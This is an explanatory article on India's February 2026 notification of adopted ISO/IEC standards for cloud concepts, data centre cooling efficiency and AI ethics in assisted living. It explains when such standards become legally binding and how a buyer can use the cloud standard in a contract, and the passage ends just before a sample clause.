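# India's February 2026 standards on cloud computing, data centre cooling and AI ethics

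## What India notified in February 2026

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) is the government body that sets India's national standards for goods and services. It establishes each Indian Standard (IS) and then announces it in the Gazette of India, the government's official journal. BIS writes some standards from scratch and adopts others from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. ISO and IEC publish information technology standards jointly, so many standard numbers in this field begin with "ISO/IEC".

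On 18 February 2026 BIS established 13 standards taken from ISO and IEC. One sets out the concepts of cloud computing. Another gives a way to measure how efficiently a data centre removes heat. A third deals with the ethics of artificial intelligence in active assisted living (AAL), which is technology that helps people, mostly older ones, to live independently. The press reported soon afterwards that India had notified its first standards for cloud computing, data centres and ethical AI. Notifying a standard means announcing it officially in the gazette, which does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. The reports were roughly right about the event but got several details wrong, and these matter to anyone who has to cite one of the standards in a contract or check a supplier's claim to have met it.

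### How an international text becomes an Indian Standard

Under Rule 22 of the BIS Rules, anyone may propose a standard in writing, including a ministry, a company, a consumer organisation or a private individual. The text of the rule is in Indian Kanoon's *Section 22 in Bureau of Indian Standards Rules, 2017* (2017), although BIS cites the rules as those of 2018. BIS passes the proposal to a Division Council, which oversees one sector. If the council sees a need, it gives the drafting to a sectional committee. The committee circulates a draft for at least a month, but may skip this step if it thinks the matter is urgent or non-controversial. It considers any comments and sends the final draft to the council's chairperson, who adopts it, and BIS then notifies it. According to BIS's *Process of Standards Formulation*, each standard is then reviewed at least once every five years, and the committee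 reaffirms, revises or withdraws it.

The committee for cloud computing and data centres is LITD 31. The BIS membership list, *LITD 31-Cloud Computing, IT & Data Centres Sectional Committee*, shows a professor from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay as chair. Members include Amazon, Google, Oracle, the IT ministry (MeitY), the ministry's testing and certification directorate (STQC) and a number of engineering colleges. BIS classifies none of the 23 members as a regulator or consumer group, but it leaves 11 unclassified. The committee also takes part in the two ISO/IEC subcommittees that cover its field, one for cloud computing and one for data centres and sustainability, so its members can try to shape a text while the international bodies are still writing it. Once the finished text arrives in India as a draft, the choice is mostly whether to accept or reject it.

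In August 2025, BIS invited comments on *Draft Amendment No. 1 to IS/ISO/IEC 30134-4:2017* (2025), which concerns the energy efficiency of servers and belongs to the same data centre series as the cooling standard. The draft did not contain the amendment. A note said the technical content "has not been enclosed" because it was identical to the ISO/IEC text, and told readers to consult that text or contact the head of the department. Anyone who wanted to comment on the content therefore had to obtain the international document first. Because this was an amendment and not a whole standard, it does not show how BIS circulated the texts of February 2026, but it suggests that public comment is a weak check on what goes into this series.

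The last step before notification can take little more than an hour. At 10:38 am on 12 October 2023, the head of BIS's electronics and IT department asked the chairman of the Division Council, Rajat Moona of IIT Gandhinagar, to approve 15 drafts from six committees, including the data centre standards on carbon usage, water usage and energy reuse. At 11:46 am, Moona (2023), in *Approval of Draft Indian Standards for Adoption*, answered with one word, "Approved". That is a short time for 15 technical documents, but the rule assigns the technical work to the committees, which had already finished it, and leaves the chairman to adopt the result.

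A standard's number shows where it came from. In "IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2 : 2023", everything after the first slash is the international number, and 2023 is the year of the international edition, not the year India adopted it. BIS calls this "identical under single numbering". When BIS alters an international text, it adds "MOD", for "modified". For example, a standard for steel balls in bearings, which BIS also established in February 2026, carries the note "ISO 3290-1 : 2014, MOD". The three documents on cloud, cooling and AI ethics have no such mark.

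### The schedule of 18 February

The Bureau of Indian Standards (2026) announced the 13 standards in a notification with the reference HQ-PUB013/1/2020-PUB-BIS (1436). The standards date from 18 February, when the Bureau established them. The notification is dated 20 February and is in issue 123 of the gazette, dated 24 February. The file's digital signature dates from the afternoon of 25 February, and its gazette identifier, CG-DL-E-25022026-270453, also contains that date.

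| Entry | Indian Standard | Subject | Replaces an earlier edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2 : 2023 | Cloud computing: concepts | No |
| 2 | IS/ISO/IEC 30134-7 : 2023 | Data centres: cooling efficiency ratio (CER) | No |
| 3 | IS/ISO/TS 55010 : 2024 | Asset management: financial and non-financial functions | Yes |
| 4, 5 | IS/ISO 55011 : 2024 and 55012 : 2024 | Asset management: public policy; people and competence | No |
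| 6, 7, 8 | IS/IEC 60793-1-44 : 2023, 1-45 : 2024 and 1-46 : 2024 | Optical fibres: measurement and test methods | Yes |
| 9 | IS/IEC 61196-1-105 : 2024 | Coaxial cables: voltage test | Yes |
| 10 | IS/IEC 62680-4-1 : 2022 | USB4 specification | No |
| 11, 12 | IS/IEC 63240-1 : 2024 and 63240-2 : 2020 | Active assisted living: reference architecture and model | No |
| 13 | IS/IEC SRD 63416 : 2023 | Ethics of AI in active assisted living | No |

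The cooling efficiency ratio in entry 2 is the heat removed from a data centre divided by the electricity used to remove it. "SRD" in entry 13 stands for Systems Reference Deliverable, a type of IEC publication. (The English version of the schedule prints the cloud entry a second time at the top of its second page, so a quick count of the rows gives 14.)

Where a standard replaces an earlier edition, both remain in force until 18 August 2026, so a manufacturer of optical fibre could follow either edition until then. The standards on cloud computing, data centre cooling and AI ethics don't replace any earlier Indian standards, so they have no overlap period.

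### Matching the press reports to the gazette

Indian Infrastructure's *India notifies standards for cloud computing, data centres and AI ethics* and Datta's *Setting Standards* (2026) both date the government notification February 25, 2026. Notification 1436 has a different date, so the two reports may be based on another document. Neither gives a reference number. Both cite Rule 15(1) of the BIS Rules, but this does not identify the notification, because BIS cites the same rule at the head of its other notifications too.

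One BIS notification really does bear the date 25 February. It has the reference 1462, and in it the Bureau of Indian Standards (2026) amended five tobacco standards, for cigarettes, cheroots, hookah paste, quiwam and snus. The date might instead mean the gazette issue of 25 February, and that issue date also turns up several BIS notifications:

- In number 1442 the Bureau of Indian Standards (2026) covered pesticides, sunglasses and carbon paper for typewriters.
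- Number 1443, also from the Bureau of Indian Standards (2026), is mostly about dentistry, with some radio receivers and Six Sigma, a method of quality management.
- Number 1448, again from the Bureau of Indian Standards (2026), runs from needle bearings to the testing of walking exoskeletons.

None of them mentions cloud computing, data centres or AI. Number 1436 is a strong match because it covers all three in one schedule and includes the unusual phrase "cooling efficiency ratio", which Datta also uses. The date given in the press probably comes from the digital signature or the gazette identifier, but the reports do not confirm this.

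In a few places, the press accounts claim more than the schedule supports. Datta writes that BIS adopted "its own formal methodology" for measuring cooling efficiency, but entry 2 is an ISO/IEC standard with an Indian prefix. He also writes that India will use power, water and carbon usage effectiveness as benchmarks. It may, but those measures come from older Indian Standards that are not among the 13.

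The larger gap concerns AI. The only AI entry in the schedule is number 13, and its title limits it to assisted living. Indian Infrastructure, however, describes standards that bring ethical considerations into the design of AI systems in general, and Datta raises reasonable concerns about bias in summarising court cases, filtering job applications, and making loan and insurance decisions. A company that advertised its hiring tool as conforming to "the BIS standard on ethical AI" would be citing a document on a different subject.

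None of the 13 entries is a standard on data localisation (storing data inside the country), disaster recovery or edge computing either. The schedule gives only titles, and a document on cloud concepts may well discuss where data is stored, but that would not make it a rule on the subject. Datta's complaint that cybersecurity gets little attention is better supported, since none of the 13 titles is about it.

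### Whether these were the first

India had published standards for cloud computing and data centres before February 2026, contrary to the claim that these were its first. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Program of Work* (2025) for LITD 31, printed on 18 December 2025, lists 14 published standards, all identical to ISO/IEC texts.

Three of the 14 standards are about the cloud. IS/ISO/IEC 17788 : 2014 gives an overview and vocabulary, IS/ISO/IEC 22123-1 : 2021 is a newer vocabulary, and IS/ISO/IEC 19944-1 : 2020 covers data categories and data flows. Three more, from the 22237 series, cover general concepts, power distribution and environmental control for data centre facilities. The remaining eight belong to the 30134 series of performance indicators, which includes power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. BIS reaffirmed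 the PUE standard in March 2023. Moona approved drafts that included carbon and water usage effectiveness that October, under a procedure that ends in notification, so reading "notified" strictly does not make the claim correct.

The same document also lists four 1986 guides as withdrawn. They dealt with the physical planning of "computer complexes", including layout, safety, security and services, so India had written guidance on buildings for computers forty years before the 2026 standards were reported as a first.

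For data centres, the February notification added Part 7 of the 30134 series, which covers the cooling efficiency ratio. In December the Indian version of the series had Parts 1 to 6, 8 and 9. For cloud computing, the notification added a document on concepts to the vocabulary India already had. These additions are useful but more modest than a founding framework. BIS already had a separate committee, LITD 30, working on AI in 2023.

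The December list shows the cloud concepts standard among the drafts that had completed circulation for comment, as expected. The cooling standard is missing from both the published standards and the drafts, yet BIS established it two months later. The committee may have treated it as non-controversial and waived circulation, as Rule 22 allows. The list may also have been out of date, and there is some reason to distrust it, because the total at the bottom is eight published standards although 14 are listed.

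### One notification among many

BIS issues many such notifications. The April issue of its newsletter, *Manak Samachar* (2026), reported 312 new and 400 revised standards for March 2026, and a total of 22,962 Indian Standards in print. The three notifications in the gazette issues of 25 February contain 46 standards in total. A notification of 3 February has the reference number 1420 (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2026), and by 1 April the numbers had reached 1516 (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2026). If the numbers are roughly sequential, as those in between suggest, BIS issued close to a hundred notifications in eight weeks, or about twelve a week.

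So a standard's appearance in the gazette is poor evidence that government policy has changed or that the government attaches particular weight to the standard. The AI ethics document and a revised standard for typewriter carbon paper were announced through the same procedure, in notifications of the same date.

It also means that the February schedule soon had company. On 9 March the Bureau of Indian Standards (2026) notified ten more standards, under reference 1477, in the gazette issue of 12 March. It had established them on 6 March. Three of them concern cloud computing and data centres:

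- IS/ISO/IEC TR 10822-1 : 2025, an overview of multi-cloud management (the running of services from several cloud providers together), with use cases. "TR" means technical report, a type of document that informs and does not set requirements.
- IS/ISO/IEC 22237-2 : 2024, on the construction of data centre buildings.
- IS/ISO/IEC 22237-6 : 2024, on security systems for data centres.

The other seven standards cover subjects ranging from QR codes to identity cards. One of them, a revised standard on test requirements for cryptographic modules, addresses a small part of the cybersecurity that Datta found missing. The March notification got far less attention than February's, but it may be more useful to someone building a data centre.

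More standards are likely to follow. The December *Program of Work* lists other drafts that are past the comment stage but appear in neither notification, including a reference architecture for cloud computing, a document on multi-cloud concepts, and a first revision of the cloud vocabulary. Contracts that take their definitions from the 2021 edition of the vocabulary may soon be citing a superseded edition.

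### Finding a standard and obtaining the text

Readers can look for the standards on the Know Your Standards portal on the BIS website. According to the BIS guide *Know Your Standards Portal* (2022), users can search by IS number or keyword to find the text of a standard, its amendments, its gazette notifications, the composition of the responsible committee and, for products, lists of licences and testing laboratories.

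1. Search for the bare digits: 22123, 30134 or 63416. BIS is not consistent in how it writes the rest. The gazette has "IS/IEC SRD 63416 : 2023", while BIS's *Weekly Standard Bulletin* (2026) for the third week of February lists the same document as "IS 63416 : 2026". The bulletin also writes "30134 (Part 7)" where the gazette has "30134-7". Someone who types the full number from one source may fail to find the record that uses the other form.
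2. Check the part and the title. The cloud vocabulary and the cloud concepts share the number 22123, and only the part distinguishes them.
3. Check the status: the edition, the number of amendments, the year of the last reaffirmation and any withdrawal. When an old and a new edition overlap, the gazette notification gives the date on which the old one lapses.
4. Open the gazette notification and note the date of establishment. An unambiguous citation gives the full gazette number and that date, for example "IS/ISO/IEC 30134-7 : 2023, established 18 February 2026".
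5. Obtain the text.

The last step may cost money. The 2022 guide describes how to download Indian Standards free of charge, and documents that India wrote itself are generally free. In the BIS list *Software and systems*, the computer-complex guides of 1986 are labelled "Download", while adopted international texts are labelled "Buy", as they are in the list *IT software and systems*. In a third BIS list, *Management systems/services and corporate social responsibilities*, India's own guide to drafting standards is free, but its second part, on how to adopt international standards, is for sale because BIS adopted it from an ISO/IEC guide. The three documents on cloud, cooling and AI ethics are all adoptions, so users will probably have to pay for them.

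BIS sets the prices of its standards under Rule 25 of the BIS Rules, according to its *Extracts from the Agenda of the 144th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2019), which cites the rule under an item on giving standards away free of cost. The lists show the word "Buy" but no price. An organisation that already owns the ISO or IEC edition of the same year has the technical content, since the Indian numbering marks the text as identical. It may only need to check the portal for Indian amendments before relying on its copy.

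## How to tell whether a standard is binding

Indian Standards are voluntary by default under rule 24 of the Government of India's *Bureau of Indian Standards Rules, 2018* (2018), which replaced the rules of 2017. A standard becomes binding if a contract stipulates it, legislation refers to it, or the government makes it mandatory by a specific order. That order is usually a Quality Control Order (QCO), which a central ministry issues under section 16 of the Government of India's *Bureau of Indian Standards Act, 2016* (2016).

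### Two kinds of notification

Much of the confusion comes from the word "notify", which Indian law uses for two different steps. BIS notifies a standard when it establishes one, which rule 15(1) allows it to do after consulting interested groups. Under section 10(4) of the Act, the standard then stays valid, meaning only that it is current, until BIS withdraws it. The central government notifies when it makes conformity compulsory. Both notifications are published in the gazette, so a reader can tell them apart by checking who issued them and under which provision.

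The Bureau of Indian Standards itself issued the February notification under rule 15(1). The schedule does not specify who must comply, the deadline for compliance, or the penalty for non-compliance.

### What section 16 covers

The central government can use section 16 in the public interest, to protect health or the environment, to prevent unfair trade practices, or for national security. It must consult BIS before it specifies what has to conform to a standard and makes the Standard Mark, the BIS mark of conformity, compulsory under a licence or certificate. The section covers "goods or article of any scheduled industry, process, system or service", so a quality control order can apply to more than physical products. The Act's definition of a service is broad enough to include cloud hosting. It defines a system as any "set of inter-related or interacting elements", which would fit a cooling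 plant.

In section 16, the phrase "scheduled industry", meaning one that falls under the Industries (Development and Regulation) Act of 1951, seems to qualify only goods and articles. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Guidelines for Enforcement Activity* (2025), however, paraphrase the power as covering the "process, system or service of scheduled industry". On that reading, a cloud provider could argue that section 16 does not apply to its business because the 1951 law does not cover it. The argument would probably fail, because section 25(3) allows the government to notify "any other goods, articles, processes, systems and services" for the same purpose.

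Section 16 also gives the government two powers that matter for data centres. It can impose "essential requirements", which are parameters that must be met for health, safety or the environment, without making a whole standard compulsory. It can also authorise an agency other than BIS to certify and enforce.

In an answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament, the government counted 187 QCOs covering 769 products, apart from two broader "horizontal" orders. Products and standards do not match one to one, but with nearly 23,000 Indian Standards in print, the great majority must still be voluntary. The number of orders may not keep growing, since a think tank has called for a review of them on grounds of cost (Business Standard, *GTRI calls for review of quality control orders to ease trade barriers*, 2026).

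### What a binding order contains

On 6 April 2026 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) issued S.O. 1739(E), a QCO on the safety of electrical appliances. It cites section 16 in its opening words and replaces a 2025 order. World Trade Scanner's *90 Electrical Appliances Under Revised QCO Order from 1 Oct* reprints the text.

| Element | Appliances order of April 2026 |
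|---|---|
| Scope | Household, commercial and similar appliances up to 250 V (single-phase) or 480 V (others), including battery-operated ones; 90 types listed |
| Standard | IS 302 (Part 1) : 2024, on general safety requirements |
| Proof of conformity | Standard Mark under a BIS licence (Scheme I) |
| Start date | 1 October 2026; 1 January 2027 for small enterprises; 1 April 2027 for micro enterprises |
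| Exemptions | Goods made in India for export; 200 imported units a year for research; appliances under another QCO |
| Existing stock | Six months to sell it, if the manufacturer has a licence or has applied for one and declares the stock to BIS |
| Certifier and enforcer | BIS |
| Penalty | As in the BIS Act |

Two companies that make the same product can therefore have different compliance dates. In December 2026, for example, a large dishwasher manufacturer already needs a licence, while a micro enterprise has until April.

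The list of appliances has a note that "the latest version of Indian Standards shall apply". So if BIS revises IS 302, every manufacturer's duties under the order change, even if the ministry issues nothing new. BIS notifications matter legally once a QCO refers to a standard in this way.

Not every QCO requires the Standard Mark. For some goods, a certificate of conformity under another scheme is enough, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards. Ministries also amend their orders, so a company that reads only the original may have the wrong deadline. In June 2026, DPIIT allowed domestic industry to buy from manufacturers with Scheme II licences instead of Scheme I (IANS, *DPIIT notifies quality control order to bolster supply chains, facilitate industry compliance*, 2026). This arrangement lasts five years and covers appliances, among other sectors (Free Press Journal, *Govt Launches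 5-Year Transition Plan To Ease Quality Norm Compliance*). In July, DPIIT gave sellers another year to clear old footwear stock (IANS, *Govt extends legacy stock clearance timeline for footwear till July 31, 2027*, 2026).

Under section 17 of the Act, nobody may make, import, sell, hire out or store for sale anything under a QCO without the Standard Mark, except under a valid licence. A breach can bring up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. The fine is at least 2 lakh rupees (200,000) for a first offence and 5 lakh for later ones, and it can reach ten times the value of the goods. If that value can't be determined, the previous year's turnover is used instead, so a company with a turnover of 50 crore rupees (500 million) would face a maximum fine of 500 crore. Section 29 bases the calculation on "goods or articles", so it is unclear how a court would apply it to a cloud service.

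Officers in charge of the business are also liable, even if they did not consent to the breach. A 2026 law revised penalties in 79 central Acts and turned many offences into civil matters, but TaxGuru's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* does not list the BIS Act among those Acts.

### Claiming to meet a voluntary standard

Even where there is no QCO, section 17(2) prohibits anyone from publicly claiming that a product, process, system or service conforms to an Indian Standard without a certificate or licence from BIS or another approved authority. The penalties are the same. A data centre company that writes "our cooling complies with IS/ISO/IEC 30134-7" on its website is therefore taking a legal risk, even though it had no duty to measure its cooling.

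The prohibition covers advertisements, sales leaflets, price lists "or the like". A statement in a confidential bid is probably outside it. A claim to meet the ISO/IEC edition under its own number may also be outside it, but that edition's text is identical to the Indian standard's, and a careful company would take legal advice before relying on the difference in numbering. Publishing the measured ratio and describing the method is safer than claiming conformity.

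### The nearest precedent for a service

The closest precedent for a QCO on a digital service is IS 19000:2022, the standard on online consumer reviews, which BIS notified in November 2022. According to Vikaspedia's *BIS framework for online consumer reviews*, compliance was to be voluntary at first, with a certification scheme to follow. If the government later made the standard mandatory, a breach might count as an unfair trade practice.

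Storyboard18's *Crackdown on fake reviews* reports that the Department of Consumer Affairs then considered a QCO under sections 16 and 25 of the Act. Companies including Amazon, Flipkart, Google and Meta endorsed the idea at a meeting, according to Udayavani, and the department said it would publish a draft for public consultation. In August 2024 a member of parliament asked for the timeline and the penalties. The minister's reply, in Lok Sabha's *QCO on Online Consumer Reviews* (2024), gave neither and described the standard as voluntary.

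The Bureau of Indian Standards' (BIS) *Conformity Assessment Scheme on IS 19000:2022* (2026) later set out how certification works. An applicant needs a process manual and must have run the process for at least one full cycle. BIS then checks the documents and audits the applicant on site. The licence covers how a company collects, moderates and publishes reviews, not the reviews themselves.

Wording alone is a poor guide to a standard's legal force. The preamble says that any organisation publishing reviews "is required to develop its process" in line with the standard, which sounds like a legal duty, but the later criteria are for an organisation "desirous of seeking certification". More than three years after notification, and with the support of the largest platforms, BIS was still presenting certification as a choice. A QCO on cloud services or data centres could come sooner, but this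 case gives little reason to expect one soon after notification.

### Contracts, tenders, licences and courts

For most companies, a contract is the most likely way for any of the three documents to become binding. Suppose a bank rents space in a data centre, and the lease requires the operator to report its cooling efficiency every year under IS/ISO/IEC 30134-7. The standard then binds the operator, but only towards the bank. If the reports do not arrive, the bank can claim damages or perhaps end the lease, and BIS has no role in the dispute.

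The operator's obligation depends on how the clause is worded. "Comply with IS/ISO/IEC 30134-7" only commits the operator to a method of measuring cooling efficiency, so a bank that wants efficient cooling has to write a required efficiency level into the lease. The parties should also decide whether they mean the 2023 edition or the latest one. If they choose the latest, a revision by BIS can change what the operator must do.

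A tender has a similar effect in two stages. During bidding, a company that cannot meet the standard is ineligible for the work but breaks no law. After the award, the requirement normally becomes part of the contract. A large public buyer can therefore spread a standard through an industry without a QCO.

A licensing authority can make conformity a condition of the licence, so a business that breaches the standard risks losing its permission to operate. A sector regulator can also write the standard into its regulations for every firm it supervises. Rule 24 doesn't define "a legislation", but the term probably includes regulations made under an Act, and firms would have to obey those under the sector's own law anyway. The appliances order allows for this route by excluding goods that already need BIS certification "under any other Act". A regulator's advisory guidelines are weaker, unless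 a licence or regulation requires firms to follow them.

A voluntary standard can still matter in a negligence claim, although Rule 24 does not mention the courts. A judge has to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, and a published national standard is an obvious document for the claimant's lawyer to cite. It would only be evidence, and the company could answer that its other precautions were just as good. The AI ethics standard seems the most likely of the three to be used this way, for example if a monitoring system failed to raise the alarm after an older person fell at home. The cooling standard is less likely to be, because inefficient cooling wastes electricity but seldom injures anyone.

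### What a QCO on each document could require

Section 16 is broad enough to cover the subjects of all three documents. It is less clear what a company would have to do, because a QCO orders something to "conform to a standard" and the three documents differ in how much they contain that a company could conform to. The following analysis does not describe a government proposal.

IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2 sets out cloud computing concepts, so a hosting service cannot be tested against it. A Quality Control Order (QCO) could sensibly regulate only labels, for instance by requiring providers to use the standard's terms in their advertising and contracts. The legal ground would be the prevention of unfair trade practices. However, a Standard Mark is poorly suited to regulating vocabulary, and the concepts would be more useful as definitions in another rule, such as one on government purchasing.

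The cooling efficiency standard is the best candidate of the three for a binding standard because an auditor can check measurements and calculations, but it contains no limit. India Briefing's *Understanding India's BIS Framework for Data Centre Efficiency* (2026) describes the BIS data centre standards as "common metrics", which is about right.

Suppose two data centres each remove 10,000 MWh of heat in a year. One uses 2,000 MWh of electricity to do so, for a cooling efficiency ratio (CER) of 5, and the other uses 4,000 MWh, for a CER of 2.5. Under a Quality Control Order (QCO) that required only conformity with the standard, both would comply as long as they measured and reported their CER correctly. If the government also set a minimum CER of 4 as an essential requirement, the second data centre would be breaking the law.

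A QCO on goods normally requires a licence before the first sale, but such an order would use a ratio based on metered energy, which cannot be calculated until the data centre is running. New data centres would therefore need a grace period or a provisional figure based on the design. The government would also have to decide whether the same minimum was fair to sites in hot and mild climates.

IS/IEC SRD 63416 offers ethical considerations for AI in assisted living. An order that AI must "conform" to these considerations would be hard to enforce, because two honest developers could weigh the same concern and reach different designs. A Quality Control Order (QCO) could more plausibly require developers to record how they dealt with each consideration and have an auditor check the record. The online review scheme works similarly. This would show that someone had thought about the ethics, which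 is useful, but not that the product treats its users well.

Some assisted living products may already be under a QCO for reasons unrelated to AI ethics. The appliances order covers "furniture with electrically motorized parts", so an adjustable bed with built-in AI monitoring would probably need the Standard Mark for electrical safety. Selling it without the mark would then be illegal, whether or not the manufacturer followed the ethics document.

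### Deciding whether to comply today

A company can work through the following checks in order.

1. **Read the notification.** If BIS issued it under rule 15, it only establishes the standard. If a ministry issued an order under section 16, go to step 3.
2. **Look for a QCO.** BIS publishes a list of products under compulsory certification. Because that list is about products, search the gazette as well for any order on a service, process or system. Search by description and not only by standard number, since a broad order can cover a product that the company had not connected with it.
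3. **Read the order with its amendments.** Check the scope, the exemptions and the start date for a company of that size.
4. **Check sector law and licences.** Look for the standard's number in the regulations and licence conditions that apply to the business.
5. **Check contracts and bids.** Include schedules and technical annexes, and any customer policies that the contract brings in by reference.
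6. **Check public claims.** Remove any statement of conformity to an Indian Standard that has no certificate or licence behind it.

The first step shows that the February notification of the three documents imposes no duty. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no QCO on any of them, but the BIS list and the gazette are stronger evidence, so a company with much at stake should check both. If it finds no order there, and nothing under steps 4 and 5, it can ignore all three documents as long as it does not advertise that it follows them.

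## How to use the cloud standard in a contract

The cloud standard, IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2 : 2023, will most likely be useful in a contract as a source of definitions. The parties can use it to define "tenant", "provider" or "multi-cloud". The buyer has to specify how much downtime is acceptable, which country the data stays in and how long a departing customer has to collect its records, because the standard does not set these terms.

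IEC's catalogue entry, *Information technology* (2023), lists the 35-page text as free, so nobody needs to buy this standard from BIS. Europe adopted the same text in April 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026), so a European supplier may already use the same definitions.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Cloud computing — Part 2* (2023) starts with the characteristics of cloud computing, the types of service and the roles of the parties. It then covers 13 "cross-cutting aspects", such as availability, portability and security, in about six pages. The last chapters are about data, virtualisation, the use of several providers, and the physical layout of a cloud.

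A buyer can use the standard in four steps: classify the service, assign the roles, specify the edition, and add measurable terms. In the invented example below, a group of six hospitals buys patient-records software from one company and scan storage from another.

### Step 1: classify the service

Six characteristics distinguish cloud computing from other kinds of IT.

| Characteristic | Meaning | What the hospital group should check |
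|---|---|---|
| Broad network access | Users reach the service over a network from many kinds of device | Whether it works on ward tablets and home laptops |
| Measured service | The provider meters use and can bill for it | Whether the bill depends on users, records or gigabytes |
| Multi-tenancy | Tenants share resources but cannot reach each other's data | Whether each hospital is a separate tenant |
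| On-demand self-service | The customer changes the service with little or no help from the provider | Whether its own IT staff can add storage |
| Rapid elasticity and scalability | Capacity grows and shrinks quickly | How long an increase takes, and its upper limit |
| Resource pooling | The provider serves its customers from a common stock of resources | Whether the group wants resources that nobody else uses |

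According to the ISO/IEC text, the analysis of a characteristic "is not always definitive". Suppose the storage company offers a fixed amount of disk space for three years, and any change needs a support ticket and a new quotation. Users reach the service over a network, but it has little self-service or elasticity. The group may still want the service, but should not pay extra for flexibility it won't get. Under the standard, the provider describes how its service scales, including any delays and limits, and the customer decides whether that is enough. The group should ask for this description and attach it to the contract.

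With resource pooling, a cloud customer generally doesn't know where its resources are, although it can usually choose a general location. A service can therefore fit the definition of cloud even if it stores patient data abroad.

The next question is what the customer can do with the service. The standard has three capability types. With application capabilities, the customer uses the provider's software. With platform capabilities, it runs its own applications in an environment that the provider supports. With infrastructure capabilities, it gets processing, storage or networking. The three best-known service categories match these types, and they differ in who controls what:

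| | Software as a service (SaaS) | Platform as a service (PaaS) | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Provider, apart from some user settings | Customer | Customer |
| Operating system | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Storage | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Network | Provider | Provider | Provider; the customer may control some parts, such as firewalls |
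| Underlying hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |

The records software is SaaS, so the records company has to install updates and fix security flaws. If the hospitals ran their own records software on IaaS, their staff would have to maintain the operating system as well as the software. Calling that arrangement a "managed cloud" in the contract could lead to a dispute over who was responsible for a security breach. The scan storage falls under another category, data storage as a service. Some categories include more than one capability type. For example, communications as a service, which might include video consultations, can offer both platform and application capabilities. A list of who maintains each layer is therefore more useful in a contract than the category label.

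The last part of the classification is the deployment model. A private cloud serves one customer, a public cloud is open to any customer, and a community cloud serves several customers with shared needs, such as hospital groups. A hybrid cloud combines models, though its exact definition depends on the edition of the vocabulary.

### Step 2: assign the roles

The standard distinguishes a party, such as a company, from a role, such as customer, provider or partner, because one company can have several roles. The records company is a provider to the hospitals. If it rents its servers from a third company, it is also that company's customer, and the hospitals have no contract with the company that holds their data. The contract should therefore make the records company responsible for its suppliers' failures. An outside firm that connects the records to the scans is a partner, because it supports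 the arrangement but provides neither service.

A second set of roles applies to personal data. The controller decides why and how to process the data, and the processor follows the controller's instructions. The hospital group would normally be the controller, and both companies would be processors. If the records company wanted to train an AI model on patient notes for its own purposes, it would be deciding why the data is processed, as a controller does. A contract that describes the company only as a processor should forbid such training or address it explicitly.

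Since the group buys from two providers, it also has a multi-cloud arrangement, for which the standard lists four matters to consider, namely identity and access management, policy, management and operations. Identity and access management is the easiest to overlook. When a doctor leaves, somebody has to close her accounts with both providers, and each provider may assume that the other's system has already sent notice of her departure.

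The group can use IS/ISO/IEC TR 10822-1 : 2025, the multi-cloud report that India adopted in March, for planning. Because it is only a technical report, the group shouldn't ask a supplier to "comply" with it. An Indian expert, Bijoyendra Roychowdhuri, leads the international series, according to the agenda in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *11th Meeting of Cloud Computing, IT & Data Centres, LITD 31* (2024). The Bureau's draft of ISO/IEC 5140, *Concepts for Multi Cloud and the Use of Multiple Cloud Services* (2025), is more conceptual and covers multi-cloud, hybrid, inter-cloud and federated cloud.

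### Step 3: fix the edition

Part 2 takes its definitions from Part 1, the vocabulary. Part 3, the reference architecture, builds on both. India has now adopted all three in their 2023 editions, but older texts are still in circulation.

| Document | Subject | Position in India |
|---|---|---|
| IS/ISO/IEC 17788 : 2014 | Overview and vocabulary | Published July 2022; still on the BIS list in December 2025 |
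| IS/ISO/IEC 22123-1 : 2021 | Vocabulary | Published August 2022; BIS lists a revision that supersedes it |
| IS/ISO/IEC 22123-1 : 2023 | Vocabulary, first revision | On the BIS portal, without a date of establishment |
| IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2 : 2023 | Concepts | Established 18 February 2026 |
| IS/ISO/IEC 22123-3 : 2023 | Reference architecture | Established 27 February 2026 |

The Bureau of Indian Standards notified Part 3 under reference 1458. Most buyers won't need it, though it could help with a large project where many companies divide up the work.

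The revised Part 1 is harder to date. The portal record, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Know your standards*, shows it as superseding the 2021 edition. It was still a draft on 18 December 2025, so the adoption is probably recent. The *Know your standards* record for the 2021 edition is also still online, and the two editions may overlap for some months. (The portal's cross-references are no help in finding out who relies on the old one. They link it to a standard for burfi, a milk sweet.)

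ISO withdrew the 2021 vocabulary in February 2023, as Genorma's *Information technology — Cloud computing — Part 1* (2021) records, about six months after India published it. Parts 1 and 2 together also replaced ISO/IEC 17788. However, the February 2026 notification did not withdraw the Indian edition of 17788, and a tender template from 2023 may still cite it.

Differences between editions can affect a contract. The Bureau's draft revision, *Information Technology — Cloud Computing Part 1* (2025), lists changes to the definitions of hybrid cloud, inter-cloud computing, customer, provider and partner. The hospitals need both the multi-cloud terms it adds and the definitions of confidentiality, integrity and information security it drops. If their contract relied on "the latest edition" to define "confidentiality", it would have lost that definition when the revision took effect.

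Even BIS's papers are inconsistent about which edition of the vocabulary applies. In Bureau of Indian Standards' *10th Meeting of Cloud Computing, IT & Data Centres, LITD 31* (2024), one table marks the 2023 vocabulary as adopted in India, while another lists only the 2021 edition. The draft of Part 2, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Cloud Computing — Part 2* (2025), names the 2021 vocabulary as the Indian counterpart, but under its rule, undated references mean the latest edition. The final foreword may have corrected this. A buyer can avoid the problem by citing both parts with their years and defining "confidentiality" in the contract.

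### Step 4: add the measurable terms

Here is a clause that sounds strict and commits the records company to very little:

> The Provider shall supply a highly available cloud service in accordance with IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2, keep patient data securely in India and give reasonable help with migration when this agreement ends.

"Highly available" has no number. "In accordance with" a document of concepts rules out almost nothing. The company might argue that "patient data" doesn't include backups or access logs, and "reasonable help" could mean a PDF manual and the phone number of a consultant. A repaired version might read as follows, with figures that the parties would have to negotiate:

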